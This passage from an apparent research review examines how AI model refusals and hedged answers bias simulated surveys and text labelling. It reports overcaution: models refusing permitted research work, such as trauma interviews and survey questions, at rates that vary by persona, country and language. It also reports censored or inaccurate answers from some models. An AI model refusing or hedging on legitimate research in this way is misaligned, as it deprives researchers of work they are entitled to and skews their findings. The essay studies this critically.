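The refusals were concentrated in certain personas. If every persona had the same 9.1% chance of refusal in each run, about 25% would have been refused at least once, and probably at most one would have been refused in all three runs. Llama refused 61.2% of personas without a high-school education at least once, compared with 4.2% of those with some college. The rate was 60.0% for ages 15 to 18 and 6.6% for ages 19 to 24. It was 42.6% for very religious personas and 7.8% for somewhat religious ones. By race, it ranged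 from 8.1% for White personas to 75.0% for those labelled "Other". Several of these groups are small (there were 35 teenagers), but the differences are too large to be chance.

The reasons in Llama's refusal messages were that it could not promote or condone abortion, that the answer options were stigmatising, or that the request involved a minor. All three concern the prompt rather than any particular answer, so these answers are plausibly missing at random, given the persona. However, a model's stated reason is weak evidence of the cause. For example, GPT-4.1's complaints about the length of Wikipedia pages were doubtful.

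### Gaps that look like answers

Some non-answers never receive a refusal code because the scoring rules treat them as valid. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the many fairness tests that ask which of several people or groups fits a description and count a refusal, or an answer such as "unknown", as a sign of fairness. The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-4 refused 98% of the questions in BBQ, a widely used multiple-choice test of social bias.

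The scoring rule can greatly change the measured rate of bias. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 questions and gives a stereotyped answer to the other two. The rate is 2% if refusals count as unbiased and 100% if they are dropped. Neither percentage measures how the model would have answered the 98 questions it refused.

The usual scoring is reasonable in one respect, because many BBQ questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them. "Unknown" is then correct, and a model that refuses to guess has not repeated a stereotype. That may be what matters to someone deciding whether a chatbot is safe to release, but it matters much less to a researcher who wants to know which group the model would favour if it did choose. Removing the "unknown" option doesn't necessarily produce a choice. Llama 3.1 8B refused 73% of BBQ's ambiguous questions with the option and 69% without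 it, although removing it did make the refusals visible.

Forced-choice surveys can also hide hedges, because they tell the model to pick one option and write nothing else. A model that would have hedged in free text can pick the middle option, and a coder can't tell whether that answer is a hedge or the persona's lack of a strong view. A dataset with no missing responses may also lack answers that real people often give. When Sharma and colleagues asked how often the persona had withheld information about her abortion from someone close to her, no model ever chose "never", although 36% of the real women did. It is unclear whether this came from caution or from a stereotype of women who have had abortions.

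Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured how large such an error can be when models label texts. Three models with about 7 billion parameters (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) classified 280 tweets as against abortion, in favour of it, or neither. The benchmark labels 67.5% of the tweets as against. With a neutral prompt, Zephyr labelled 27.9% as against, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labelled 43.9% that way. All three models used "neither" too often.

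Kotte also tried a prompt that stressed safety, one that described the model as a "deterministic text-classification function", and one that let the model reason before answering. Mistral with reasoning gave the best result, 53.9%, which was still 13.6 points too low. The safety prompt lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1% and Zephyr's to 25.0% but slightly raised Qwen's.

Reluctance may not explain the whole error. Two-thirds of the tweets were against, so random mistakes would also lower that share, and a model guessing evenly among three labels would label about 33% of tweets "against". Random mistakes could explain much of the result for Mistral and Qwen. They explain Zephyr's result less well, since it stayed below 30% with every prompt. Kotte had no base models for comparison, so the audit can't show that alignment caused the error. It also covers only one topic and three small models,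 and current models may do much better.

The software that reads the labels can also record a hedge as an answer. When a model reasoned before answering, Kotte's program looked for a label in the last line and, if it found none, took the last valid label anywhere in the text. A rule like this could record "I can't tell whether the author is against abortion or in favor" as "favor".

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, looked more directly for a link with safety training. They asked four open models to label posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, as pro-Russian, pro-Ukrainian or neutral. Experts had found that most of the posts were pro-Russian, but every model labelled most of them neutral. The researchers had already ranked the models by how often they refused prompts that invited stereotypes. Llama 2 refused most often, followed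 by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, and the models ranked in the same order by how often they labelled posts neutral.

This fits the idea that safety training pushes models towards neutral labels, but the evidence is weak. Four models would fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. The differences in neutral labelling were also small, and Falcon, which often completed offensive prompts, was nearly as neutral as Llama.

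The human labels are also open to question. Experts produced them by correcting the output of an earlier model, GPT-3.5, so they had seen its labels. They changed the label of one post, about Hungary refusing to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy, from neutral to pro-Russian. The prompt had defined neutral posts as factual updates that assign no blame, so "neutral" is a defensible label for that post. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what counts as taking a side.

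### Why hedging is measurement error

Let Y be the correct answer, as before, and Y* the answer in the data file. When the software detects a refusal, R is 0 and there is no Y*. When a hedge is recorded as a neutral answer, R is 1 and Y* differs from Y. Statisticians call this measurement error, or misclassification when the answers are categories. A coder who recognises a hedge in free text can still treat it as missing data by setting R to 0, but can't identify the hedge if the file contains only a tick beside "neither".

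The distinction matters because the standard remedies for missing data all start from R, and none of them works if R is always 1. Weighting gives more influence to the kinds of persona whose answers are often missing, so it changes nothing if no answers are recorded as missing. Imputation has no blank cells to fill. Selection models can't estimate how the chance of a blank depends on the answer. Worst-case bounds are the lowest and highest values an estimate could take, whatever the missing answers were. For a percentage, the distance between them equals the share of answers recorded as missing. If Zephyr's labels are complete, both bounds on the share of tweets against abortion are 27.9%, when the correct figure is 67.5%.

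A researcher who suspects hedging could treat every neutral answer as missing. Suppose that 68 of 100 tweets are against abortion, 16 are in favour and 16 are neither, and that a model labels 44 as against, 16 as in favour and 40 as neither. If the 40 are treated as missing, the share against could be anywhere from 44% to 84%. This range contains the true 68%, but it is very wide and is valid only if the other 60 labels are correct. Dropping the 40 instead would give 44 out of 60, or 73%, which is too high because 16 of the dropped tweets really were neutral. Only an outside source of correct answers can separate the real neutrals from the hedges.

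### What to report

Researchers running a simulated survey should keep one row for every attempt, including failed ones. Each row should record the question, persona, experimental condition, run number, exact model version, date and route of access. It should also include the raw text, stop reason, outcome code and extracted answer. The outcome codes should separate answers, refusals, hedges, filter blocks and technical errors. Other researchers can then apply a different counting rule or rerun the detector. Bose released 41,904 logged trials with the code.

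The paper itself should give the number of attempts and the count of each outcome, broken down by question, persona group, condition, run and model version. An overall rate isn't enough, because a refusal rate of 5% could mean that the model refused one question in 20 for every persona or every question for one persona in 20, and these affect the results very differently. In an experiment, refusals that occur mostly in one condition can create a difference between conditions where there was none. Counts by run and version would reveal unannounced changes like those in GPT-4.1. The paper should also state the counting rule, the number of retries, what happened to refused cases, and the detector's precision and recall on a hand-checked sample from the same study.

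Researchers need a separate check against correct labels to catch hedges recorded as answers. Kotte recommends hand-labelling 50 to 100 examples that cover all the categories, and advises against comparing only the totals. In a test with 500 tweets, 43% of them hateful, Zephyr's estimate was exactly 43% because its errors cancelled out. It missed about 68 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 harmless ones. Such errors may not cancel out in comparisons between groups or over time. A sample of 50 measures a percentage to within about 14 points, and a sample of 100 to within about 10. Samples of this size can catch errors as large as those in the abortion tweets, but detecting a five-point error would require a sample several times larger.

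## Which viewpoints disappear, and whose?

Researchers have found that no single opinion or group accounts for all the missing and distorted answers. Both problems can depend on the position a model has to take, the question, the person described, the country or the language, and models often differ in which of these matters.

The studies also measure different things. Some count refusals, and a few also count hedges. Others measure only fidelity, meaning how closely a model's output matches real people's answers or the character it has to play. Low fidelity has many possible causes besides alignment. For example, a model could answer every question about conspiracy theories and still misjudge how many people believe them because its training text misrepresented how common those beliefs are.

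### Hostile opinions and unflattering traits

Lyman and colleagues found that alignment mainly reduced the negative opinions of personas who disliked a group. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), a fact-checking experiment, found that the side a model has to take also affects how often it refuses. When asked to write documents about 500 contested claims, the model refused 5.3% of the time if it had to support the claim, and 0.1% if it had to criticise the claim, be objective, or had no instruction about stance. The claims were the same each time, so the extra refusals came from the position requested. In a survey where the model has to supply the position itself, answers lost to refusals like these would be missing not at random.

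For traits and beliefs, the broadest evidence concerns fidelity only. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, from moral dilemmas to attitude surveys. Aligned models had to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. The score is

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)),

where P is the human distribution, Q is the model's, U spreads the answers evenly over the options, and TVD is the total variation distance. (In practice, the researchers averaged the denominator over each dataset.) A perfect match scores 100, an even spread scores 0, and anything worse than an even spread is negative. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall.

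Even the top five models often scored below zero on a test of Machiavellianism, the willingness to manipulate others, and on belief in conspiracies. Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment may inhibit the simulation of such views. Other results in the same breakdown make this less certain. The models did just as badly at predicting how funny people find jokes, a task that conflicts less obviously with the aims of alignment. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, well above its overall score of 34.6. All five models were aligned, so the breakdown can't show whether base models do better on these topics. The task also asked for estimates about a group, and a model that won't voice a conspiracy theory may still estimate how many people believe it.

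In the comparison of 13 base models with their aligned versions, alignment raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, and alignment lowered the score on the most divided questions. An aligned model can therefore underestimate support for an ordinary opinion simply because it puts too much weight on another answer. However, the researchers read the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the answer letters but asked the aligned models to state percentages, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the method.

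In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models play 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels. They prompted each model to act as an expert actor and gave it a character profile and a scene. Another language model then deducted points for each inconsistency with the character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The pattern held whether the prompt was in the first or third person, and with or without step-by-step reasoning.

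Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. This matters for simulated surveys because many respondents will put their own interests first when asked about taxes or sharing, though few are villains.

The benchmark measured fidelity, and the failures it found would not show up as refusals. In one scene, a scheming queen confronts a paranoid king and tries to talk her way into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the aggression but replaced the manipulation with a shouting match full of open insults and physical threats.

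The decline in scores as characters become less moral is well supported, but its cause is less clear. Yi and colleagues blame safety training, partly because "hypocritical" and "deceitful" were among the villains' most heavily penalised traits, with penalties of 3.55 and 3.54. But "loyal" had a penalty of 3.43 among moral paragons, higher than the 3.33 for "cruel" among villains. They also single out the Claude models as highly aligned and weak at playing villains, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest villain scores. The study had no base models for comparison.

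### Questions that models leave blank

Models leave some questions unanswered regardless of the persona they are given. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten commercial models 53 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each and without a persona. The 53 include alternative wordings of the same question. The share of refused or invalid answers ranged from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. It was 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for DeepSeek V4.

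To compare the models, the researchers kept only the items that every model had answered at least once. This removed eight items, most of them on controversial topics or specific institutions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone had failed to answer seven items in all 20 attempts, whereas the DeepSeek and Mistral models had answered every item at least once. One model's failure to answer can thus remove a question from the results of all the others.

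The eight items included the two that human respondents skipped most. One asked people to place themselves on a left-right scale, and 14.9% did not answer. The other asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment in the workplace, and 13.2% did not answer. All other items had human nonresponse rates below 10%.

This overlap does not show that the models reproduce people's reluctance to answer. About 85% of people placed themselves on the left-right scale, while at least one model never did, and the reasons for not answering probably differ. Some people may not know what "left" and "right" mean or may want to keep their politics private. A model without a persona has no obvious place on the scale, so refusing may be the most accurate answer it can give. The overlap is still a problem for anyone hoping to use simulated answers to fill gaps in a real survey, because the models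 may also refuse the questions that people skip.

Refusals were concentrated in a few questions for some models but not for others. Without the eight difficult questions, GPT-5.5's refusal rate falls from 4.6% to 0.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 19.5% to 7.4%. The rate for Mistral Medium 3.5 at high reasoning effort barely changes, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Dropping those questions would therefore make the GPT-5.5 dataset nearly complete, but with no data on those subjects, and would not reduce Mistral Medium's refusal rate.

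The text around a question can also determine whether a model answers it. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran experiments on how motives affect people's opinions. One experiment asked every group the same question about a US energy law, but some participants had to justify their opinion in terms of their party. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to answer in the control group, where the prompt gave no motive. Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer only when the prompt gave a partisan motive.

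### The speaker and the target

A prompt can present a group as the speaker or as the target of the speech, and refusals can depend on either. *No for Some, Yes for Others* varied the speaker by asking 16 open models to classify texts while playing one of 15 personas, defined by gender, race, religion or disability. The average refusal rate was 1.4% for judging how two sentences relate, 5.6% for rating politeness and 14.7% for rating offensiveness.

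Two old models account for much of the last figure. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused 77% of the offensiveness prompts, and the 13-billion-parameter version refused 87%. The other 14 models averaged about 5%.

Refusal rates were highest for Black personas, averaging 14.7% across models, followed by White personas at 12.3%. The rate was about 8% for transgender and Muslim personas, and just over 4% for male and able-bodied personas. Mentioning race may be enough to make some models cautious about judging offensive language, since simply protecting minorities wouldn't explain the high rate for White personas.

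The effect of personas on refusal rates varied greatly between models. Llama 2 13B refused about 75% of the offensiveness prompts without a persona, and adding a persona raised that rate by only 12 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% with a persona and almost none without. Overall, the choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task, the persona, and the wording of the prompt.

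The researchers conclude that personas affect refusal less as models become more capable. This holds for Llama and Qwen. Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1% of the offensiveness prompts. It is much smaller than the Llama 2 models, so newer training is a more likely reason than size. Gemma's refusal rate, however, rose from 0.2% for the first 7-billion-parameter version to 13.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the counted refusals may have been answers. The researchers identified refusals by matching the opening words of each output against a list of phrases, without checking by hand. The list included "no" followed by a comma or full stop. At least some of the persona prompts began "Would a Black person classify", and an ordinary answer to that question could also start with "no".

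Khorramrouz and Levy varied the group targeted by toxic requests. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for an essay on why a group should not hold senior jobs in technology firms, and inserted 41 groups into each. They counted both full refusals and partial ones, in which the model complied but added a disclaimer or an ethical warning. Among religious groups, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B all refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Mexicans were among the three nationalities that drew the most refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among those that drew the fewest. The models generally refused requests about transgender people more often than those about men or women, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

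These requests came from a malicious user, not from a persona in a survey. If refusals followed the same pattern for simulated respondents, they would predictably bias a study of prejudice. Suppose a population is equally hostile to Jews and to Taoists. More of the hostile answers about Jews would be missing, so the population would appear to dislike Taoists more.

Refusal rates for single characteristics are not enough to predict the rate for a combination. When the researchers combined a highly protected nationality or religion with "men" or "women", the refusal rate usually fell between the two separate rates. When they added a transgender identity to a less protected nationality or religion, the rate often rose sharply, and in GPT-4o it sometimes exceeded the rate for transgender people alone.

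Nationality also had a large effect on refusals in a more recent test. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts involving North Koreans and 20 of 60 involving Americans, a ratio of 2.15 with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.3. The usual processing would have deleted these refusals before calculating any bias score, so the scores could not have reflected this difference.

### Testimony about violence

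Refusals can also remove real people's words. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, to find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. They mostly split the transcripts into passages of up to 256 tokens (somewhat fewer than 256 words) and asked for the themes in each one. Many prompts told the model to act as an anthropologist studying survivors' experiences.

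On average, the models refused 44% of requests, with a standard deviation of 25 points across 118 experiments. They ignored up to 65% of some men's accounts. The most common reason given was the description of violence, which was the subject of the study. The models also often refused passages about sex and race, although the interviews were partly about risky sexual behaviour among young Black men. A racial slur almost guaranteed a refusal, even when the speaker did not use it as an insult.

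Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models are biased against both African American English and survivors' experiences. Their evidence is weaker on dialect than on violence because they did not rewrite the same passages in standard English, so they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of slurs and explicit language.

The quality scores did not reflect the loss. The researchers measured the share of the human coders' 11 final themes that the models also found, and it had almost no correlation with the refusal rate. In the best runs, the models found all 11. This is probably because a theme counted as found if it matched a single machine-generated theme from anywhere in the 21 interviews, which averaged about 11,500 words each. A model could ignore most of one man's account and still get a perfect score. The loss would affect a count of how many men had raised a theme, or a description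 of any one of them.

Larger models might refuse less, but researchers with confidential interviews can't always use them. Zhu and colleagues ran open models on university computers to protect the men's privacy, and their hardware limited the size of the models.

### Countries, candidates and languages

In election studies, whether a model refuses can depend on something as specific as the country. Ricciuti (2025), in *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections*, asked four models to vote for either a left-wing or a right-wing candidate in each of ten countries, 100 times per country. Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash never refused. The other two refused much more often for some countries than for others.

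| Election | Candidates | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused | GPT-4o refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Mélenchon, Le Pen | 94% | 79% |
| Polish | Czarzasty, Kaczyński | 41% | 93% |
| Czech | Hamáček, Okamura | 19% | 69% |
| Swedish | Andersson, Åkesson | 10% | 59% |
| Italian | Schlein, Meloni | 9% | 29% |
| Dutch | Klaver, Wilders | 5% | 39% |
| Spanish | Sánchez, Abascal | 1% | 51% |
| German | Scholz, Merz | 1% | 14% |
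| Romanian | Ciolacu, Cîțu | 0% | 38% |
| Belgian | Magnette, De Wever | 0% | 19% |

The same four elections top the list for both models, although different companies trained the models. It is unclear what these elections have in common. A hard-right candidate is not enough to cause refusals, because Claude almost always voted when the choice included Geert Wilders or Santiago Abascal.

The "stupid" persona raised GPT-4o's refusal rate and lowered Claude's. Averaged over the ten elections, GPT-4o refused 49% of the time without a persona, 71% as a "very intelligent and knowledgeable" person and 81% as a "very stupid and ignorant" one. Claude's corresponding rates were 18%, 22% and 3%. In the French election, the "stupid" persona cut Claude's refusals from 94 to 8 out of 100, and the other 92 votes all went to Marine Le Pen. A rate measured without a persona is therefore a poor guide to how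 often a model will refuse in a silicon sample, which uses personas.

Refusals can also depend on the candidate in a question, as when Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate Kamala Harris's popularity but not Donald Trump's. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* excluded four models from its results for Harris and three for Trump because they refused or gave no usable percentages. The researchers warn that the remaining models may be a nonrandom subset that is more willing to make confident forecasts. The results for the two candidates also come from slightly different sets of models.

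Models with similar overall refusal rates can differ in how evenly they treat countries. *Poli-Bias* (2026) gave models pairs of prompts about international conflicts, with the countries' roles swapped between versions. GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of prompts and Qwen3.5-122B refused 22.2%, but GPT-OSS refused only one version of a pair in 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.0% for Qwen. Qwen also partially refused another 21.2% of prompts, while GPT-OSS partially refused none. Favouritism towards a country is only one possible reason for the uneven treatment. Swapping the countries can produce an implausible scenario, and Qwen often rejected the premise of one version but not the other.

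Models from China refuse questions about Chinese politics much more often than models from elsewhere. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about protests, dissidents, Taiwan and similar subjects, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

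Pan and Xu tested some other explanations. Refusals fell when the models were asked in English, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so Chinese-language training text is unlikely to be the only cause. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models probably weren't just less capable or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. These results are consistent with government censorship, but as Pan and Xu say, their observational study can't prove the cause. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared political requests with non-political ones of similar severity and found that refusals by the Chinese model Doubao were specific to politics.

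Pan and Xu also looked at the answers the models did give, which a refusal count would leave out. DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. Another reply, about internet censorship, left out the censorship and praised the government for managing the internet according to law.

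Refusal rates can vary very irregularly with language and context. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98% of the votes when given a brief prompt in German, but 13% when given full background information. By contrast, Grok refused 50–73% of the votes in French and 22–27% in German when the prompts were longer, but under 9% otherwise. Mistral refused 42% of brief prompts in Romansh, a language spoken by a small Swiss minority. A researcher who compared French-speaking and German-speaking personas, each in their own language, could therefore mistake a difference in refusals for a difference in opinion.

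### Do conservative views vanish most?

Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on AI and polling is one source for the idea that conservative views are affected most. Pew claims that AI represents Republicans less accurately than Democrats, but the Q&A gives no refusal rates. A model can misrepresent Republicans by leaving out their views, but also by making those views too extreme.

There is evidence that current models exaggerate partisan differences. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) gave three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was too wide, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it did among people. Answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were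 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as they were among people. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three on every measure. These are again measures of fidelity, but they suggest that the people most likely to disappear are those who disagree with their own party on some issues.

The most direct comparison of refusals found more of them with conservative biographies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked models the same political questions with different biographies attached. Llama 3.1 8B refused 34.6% of the time with a conservative biography and 21.2% with a liberal one. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the rates were 25.5% and 16.2%. Llama 4 Scout refused 13.5% of the time with a conservative biography, 4.4 times its rate with a liberal one.

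This is good evidence that these three models treat the two sides differently, but it does not show that conservatives lose the most answers of any group. Llama 3.1 8B refused most often when the biography indicated an Indigenous person, at 43% overall and 72% for questions about Gaza. Both political labels raised Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate above the 11.9% for a politically neutral biography. The study's summary of refusal patterns covers only models that refused at least 1% of questions. The biographies also appear to describe the user asking the question, and a model may treat a conservative user differently from a conservative character it is asked to play.

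Other studies find little or no partisan difference in refusals. In Lyman and colleagues' experiment, party produced almost no gap between base and aligned models in whether they gave an opinion. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found almost no refusals in its control condition when the prompt included a persona, so any partisan gap there could only be small. The 92 votes for Le Pen show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could readily give a right-wing answer in character. GPT-4o's refusals are harder to interpret. It refused most as the "stupid" persona, which moved the other three models to the right, so it may have been suppressing right-wing votes. But it also refused more as the "intelligent" persona, under which the others mostly kept voting left.

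Religion may account for some of what looks like a partisan effect. The Llama model that Sharma and colleagues tested on abortion stigma refused far more often when given very religious personas than somewhat religious ones. In the *SimBench* study, telling a model how religious a group was lowered its score by 9.9 points on average, compared with 5.0 points for political affiliation or ideology. The benchmark used questions on which groups differ strongly, so these drops are probably larger than usual. In the United States, religious people are more often conservative, and a study that varies only party or only religiosity can't separate the two. But *No for Some, Yes for Others* found relatively few refusals for Christian personas, so a religious label does not always lead to more refusals.

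Hedging could also favour one side, but there is even less evidence of this. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* scored how evenly models handled political requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each scored 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 82% and Grok 4.3 scored 53%. These scores do not show which side got weaker help, and the study does not break down by party how often the models hedged.

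The evidence therefore supports only the claim that some models refuse more often when they have information suggesting that the user is conservative. It is not known whether current models generally refuse more when playing a conservative, or hedge more when a persona's opinion is conservative. Refusal rates also don't show whether the missing answers would have been more conservative than the remaining ones. If they would have been, the sample contains too few conservatives, and those who remain are too moderate on average.

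## How far can refusals move a result?

A short formula gives the exact error that refusals cause in an average, and similar arithmetic works for comparisons, correlations and trends. Knowing only that a model refuses more often for some opinions than for others isn't enough to work out how wrong an estimate is.

### The error in an average

As before, Y is the answer the model would give if it never refused, and R is 1 when the file holds that answer. For a yes-or-no measure, Y is 1 for a hostile answer and 0 for any other, so its average, E[Y], is the share of hostile answers. The average over the recorded answers adds up Y only in the rows where R is 1:

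E[Y | R = 1] = E[YR] / P(R = 1).

The covariance of Y and R measures whether the two tend to be high together. By definition,

Cov(Y, R) = E[YR] − E[Y] × P(R = 1).

Solving this for E[YR], putting the result into the first equation and subtracting E[Y] from both sides gives

E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, R) / P(R = 1).

The left side is the bias, which is the recorded average minus the model quantity. The covariance on the right is zero if hostile answers are as likely to be recorded as other answers, and negative if they are less likely. The divisor, P(R = 1), is the share of answers recorded, so a given covariance produces a larger bias when that share is smaller.

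Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, stresses that this identity is exact. It is algebra, so it holds whatever caused the gaps. But it requires the recorded values to be correct, and they aren't if the file contains hedges coded as neutral answers. The formula also can't be used to calculate the bias from the file alone, because the covariance depends on the missing answers.

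The same bias can be written as

P(R = 0) × (E[Y | R = 1] − E[Y | R = 0]),

the refusal rate times the difference between the recorded and the missing averages. This form shows why the refusal rate alone does not give the bias. The rate only sets a limit: if a model refuses 5% of the time, the refusals cannot move a percentage by more than five points. How much of that they use up depends on how different the missing answers are.

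### A thousand invented personas

In this invented example, a researcher runs 1,000 personas, of whom 300 would give a hostile answer if the model never refused. The model refuses half of those 300 and 5% of the other 700, which makes 150 + 35 = 185 refusals. That leaves 815 answers, 150 of them hostile, so the estimated hostile share is 18.4% instead of the 30% it would be without refusals.

E[YR] is 0.150, since 150 of the 1,000 personas are both hostile and recorded. The covariance is 0.150 − 0.300 × 0.815 = −0.0945. Dividing by 0.815 gives −0.116, so the estimate is 11.6 points too low. In the second form, 81.1% of the missing answers are hostile, compared with 18.4% of the recorded ones. Multiplying that difference by the missing share, 0.185, also gives 11.6 points.

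The next table keeps the number of refusals at 185 and changes only which personas the model refuses.

| Personas refused | Hostile answers recorded | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the hostile ones, 5% of the rest | 150 of 815 | 18.4% |
| 185 at random | 244.5 of 815 on average | 30.0% on average |
| 185 hostile ones | 115 of 815 | 14.1% |
| 185 others | 300 of 815 | 36.8% |

Random refusals cause no bias on average, though the estimate from a single run will usually differ from 30% by a fraction of a point, depending on which personas refused. With a refusal rate of 18.5%, the estimate can therefore be far too low, about right or too high.

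Running more personas doesn't correct the error. The usual 95% margin of error for the first row is about 2.7 points either way, so the researcher would report a range of roughly 16% to 21%, which excludes the correct figure. With 100,000 personas and the same refusal pattern, the estimate would still be 18.4%, but the margin would shrink to 0.3 points. Because simulated respondents cost little, a researcher can easily run enough of them to become very confident in a wrong estimate.

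Meng rewrites the formula to show what drives the error:

bias = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here ρ is the correlation between Y and R, f is the share recorded, and σ is the standard deviation of Y, a measure of how much the answers vary. The invented survey gives −0.531 × 0.476 × 0.458 = −0.116. A much weaker correlation can still distort the result if only a small share of the population is recorded. From a large survey of the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it. With that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a simple random sample of 400.

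Evidence from human surveys also shows that response rates are a poor guide to bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between the two. It also describes a test in which Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day survey, with a 25% response rate, alongside a slower and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points in the other seven.

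Simulated surveys can also lose many answers with little bias. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), five models filled in questionnaires about how students manage their own learning, and between 14% (GPT) and 35% (LLaMa) of the answers were missing. The researchers judged them missing completely at random, on the grounds that the gaps depended on an item's position and not on the answer. That is plausible, since the subject gives a model little reason to refuse. If they are right, the missing answers make the LLaMa averages less precise but do not bias them, whereas the invented survey is off by 11.6 points with about half as many gaps.

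### Comparing groups

Many researchers care more about the difference between two groups or two prompt versions than about the level of an opinion. The bias in a difference is the bias in one average minus the bias in the other, so equal biases cancel out, but unequal ones can create a difference or hide one.

A second set of 1,000 invented personas, from another religion, is also 30% hostile. The model refuses 5% of their answers regardless of content, so the estimate stays at 30%. In the file, the first religion appears 11.6 points less hostile than the second, although the two are equally hostile. If only 18% of the second set were hostile, the estimates would be 18.4% and 18%, and a real gap of 12 points would almost disappear.

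Equal refusal rates do not prevent a false gap. If the model had refused 185 personas at random in the second set, both groups would have had a refusal rate of 18.5%, and the false gap would still have averaged 11.6 points. Randomly assigning prompts to conditions, as in an experiment, does not help either, because the model refuses after the assignment.

Refusals can change the gap between two groups even if the model applies the same rule to both. Suppose that 30% of one group's answers and 60% of the other's would be hostile, and that the model refuses half of the hostile answers and 5% of the others in each group. The recorded figures are then 18.4% and 44.1%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 25.7. The odds ratio, however, does not change. With 1,000 answers per group, the odds (hostile answers to others) are 300/700 in the first group and 600/400 in the second, which is 3.5 times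 as high. After the refusals they are 150/665 and 300/380, and the ratio is still 3.5 because the rule multiplies the odds in both groups by the same amount. A researcher could rely on this only if refusal depended on the answer alone, and in practice it often depends on the persona as well.

Refusals can leave one side of a comparison with almost no data. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* randomly assigned political identities to scripted users, who then pressed six AI systems for their views. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time and other users almost never. An average of its recorded positions on abortion would mostly reflect its answers to strong conservatives, with almost no answers to other users for comparison. The study avoids this problem by treating refusal as a separate outcome. It assigned identities to users rather than to personas,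 but a simulated survey could lose one side of a comparison in the same way.

The arithmetic can also show that a refusal matters little. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, the nine models that gave usable figures all overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. Their median was about 60%, some 10 to 15 points above the polls. If the nine averaged 60% and Claude 3 Haiku, which refused only the Harris question, had predicted 0%, adding it would only have lowered the average to 54%. Its refusal therefore can't explain an overestimate of 10 points or more. (The calculation leaves out the three sources that were unusable for both candidates.)

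### Correlations and spread

The National Research Council reports that nonresponse can bias averages substantially without biasing the association between two variables, and that researchers have studied this too little. The odds ratio above is an example of an association that refusals do not bias. In other cases, refusals create an association between variables that are unrelated.

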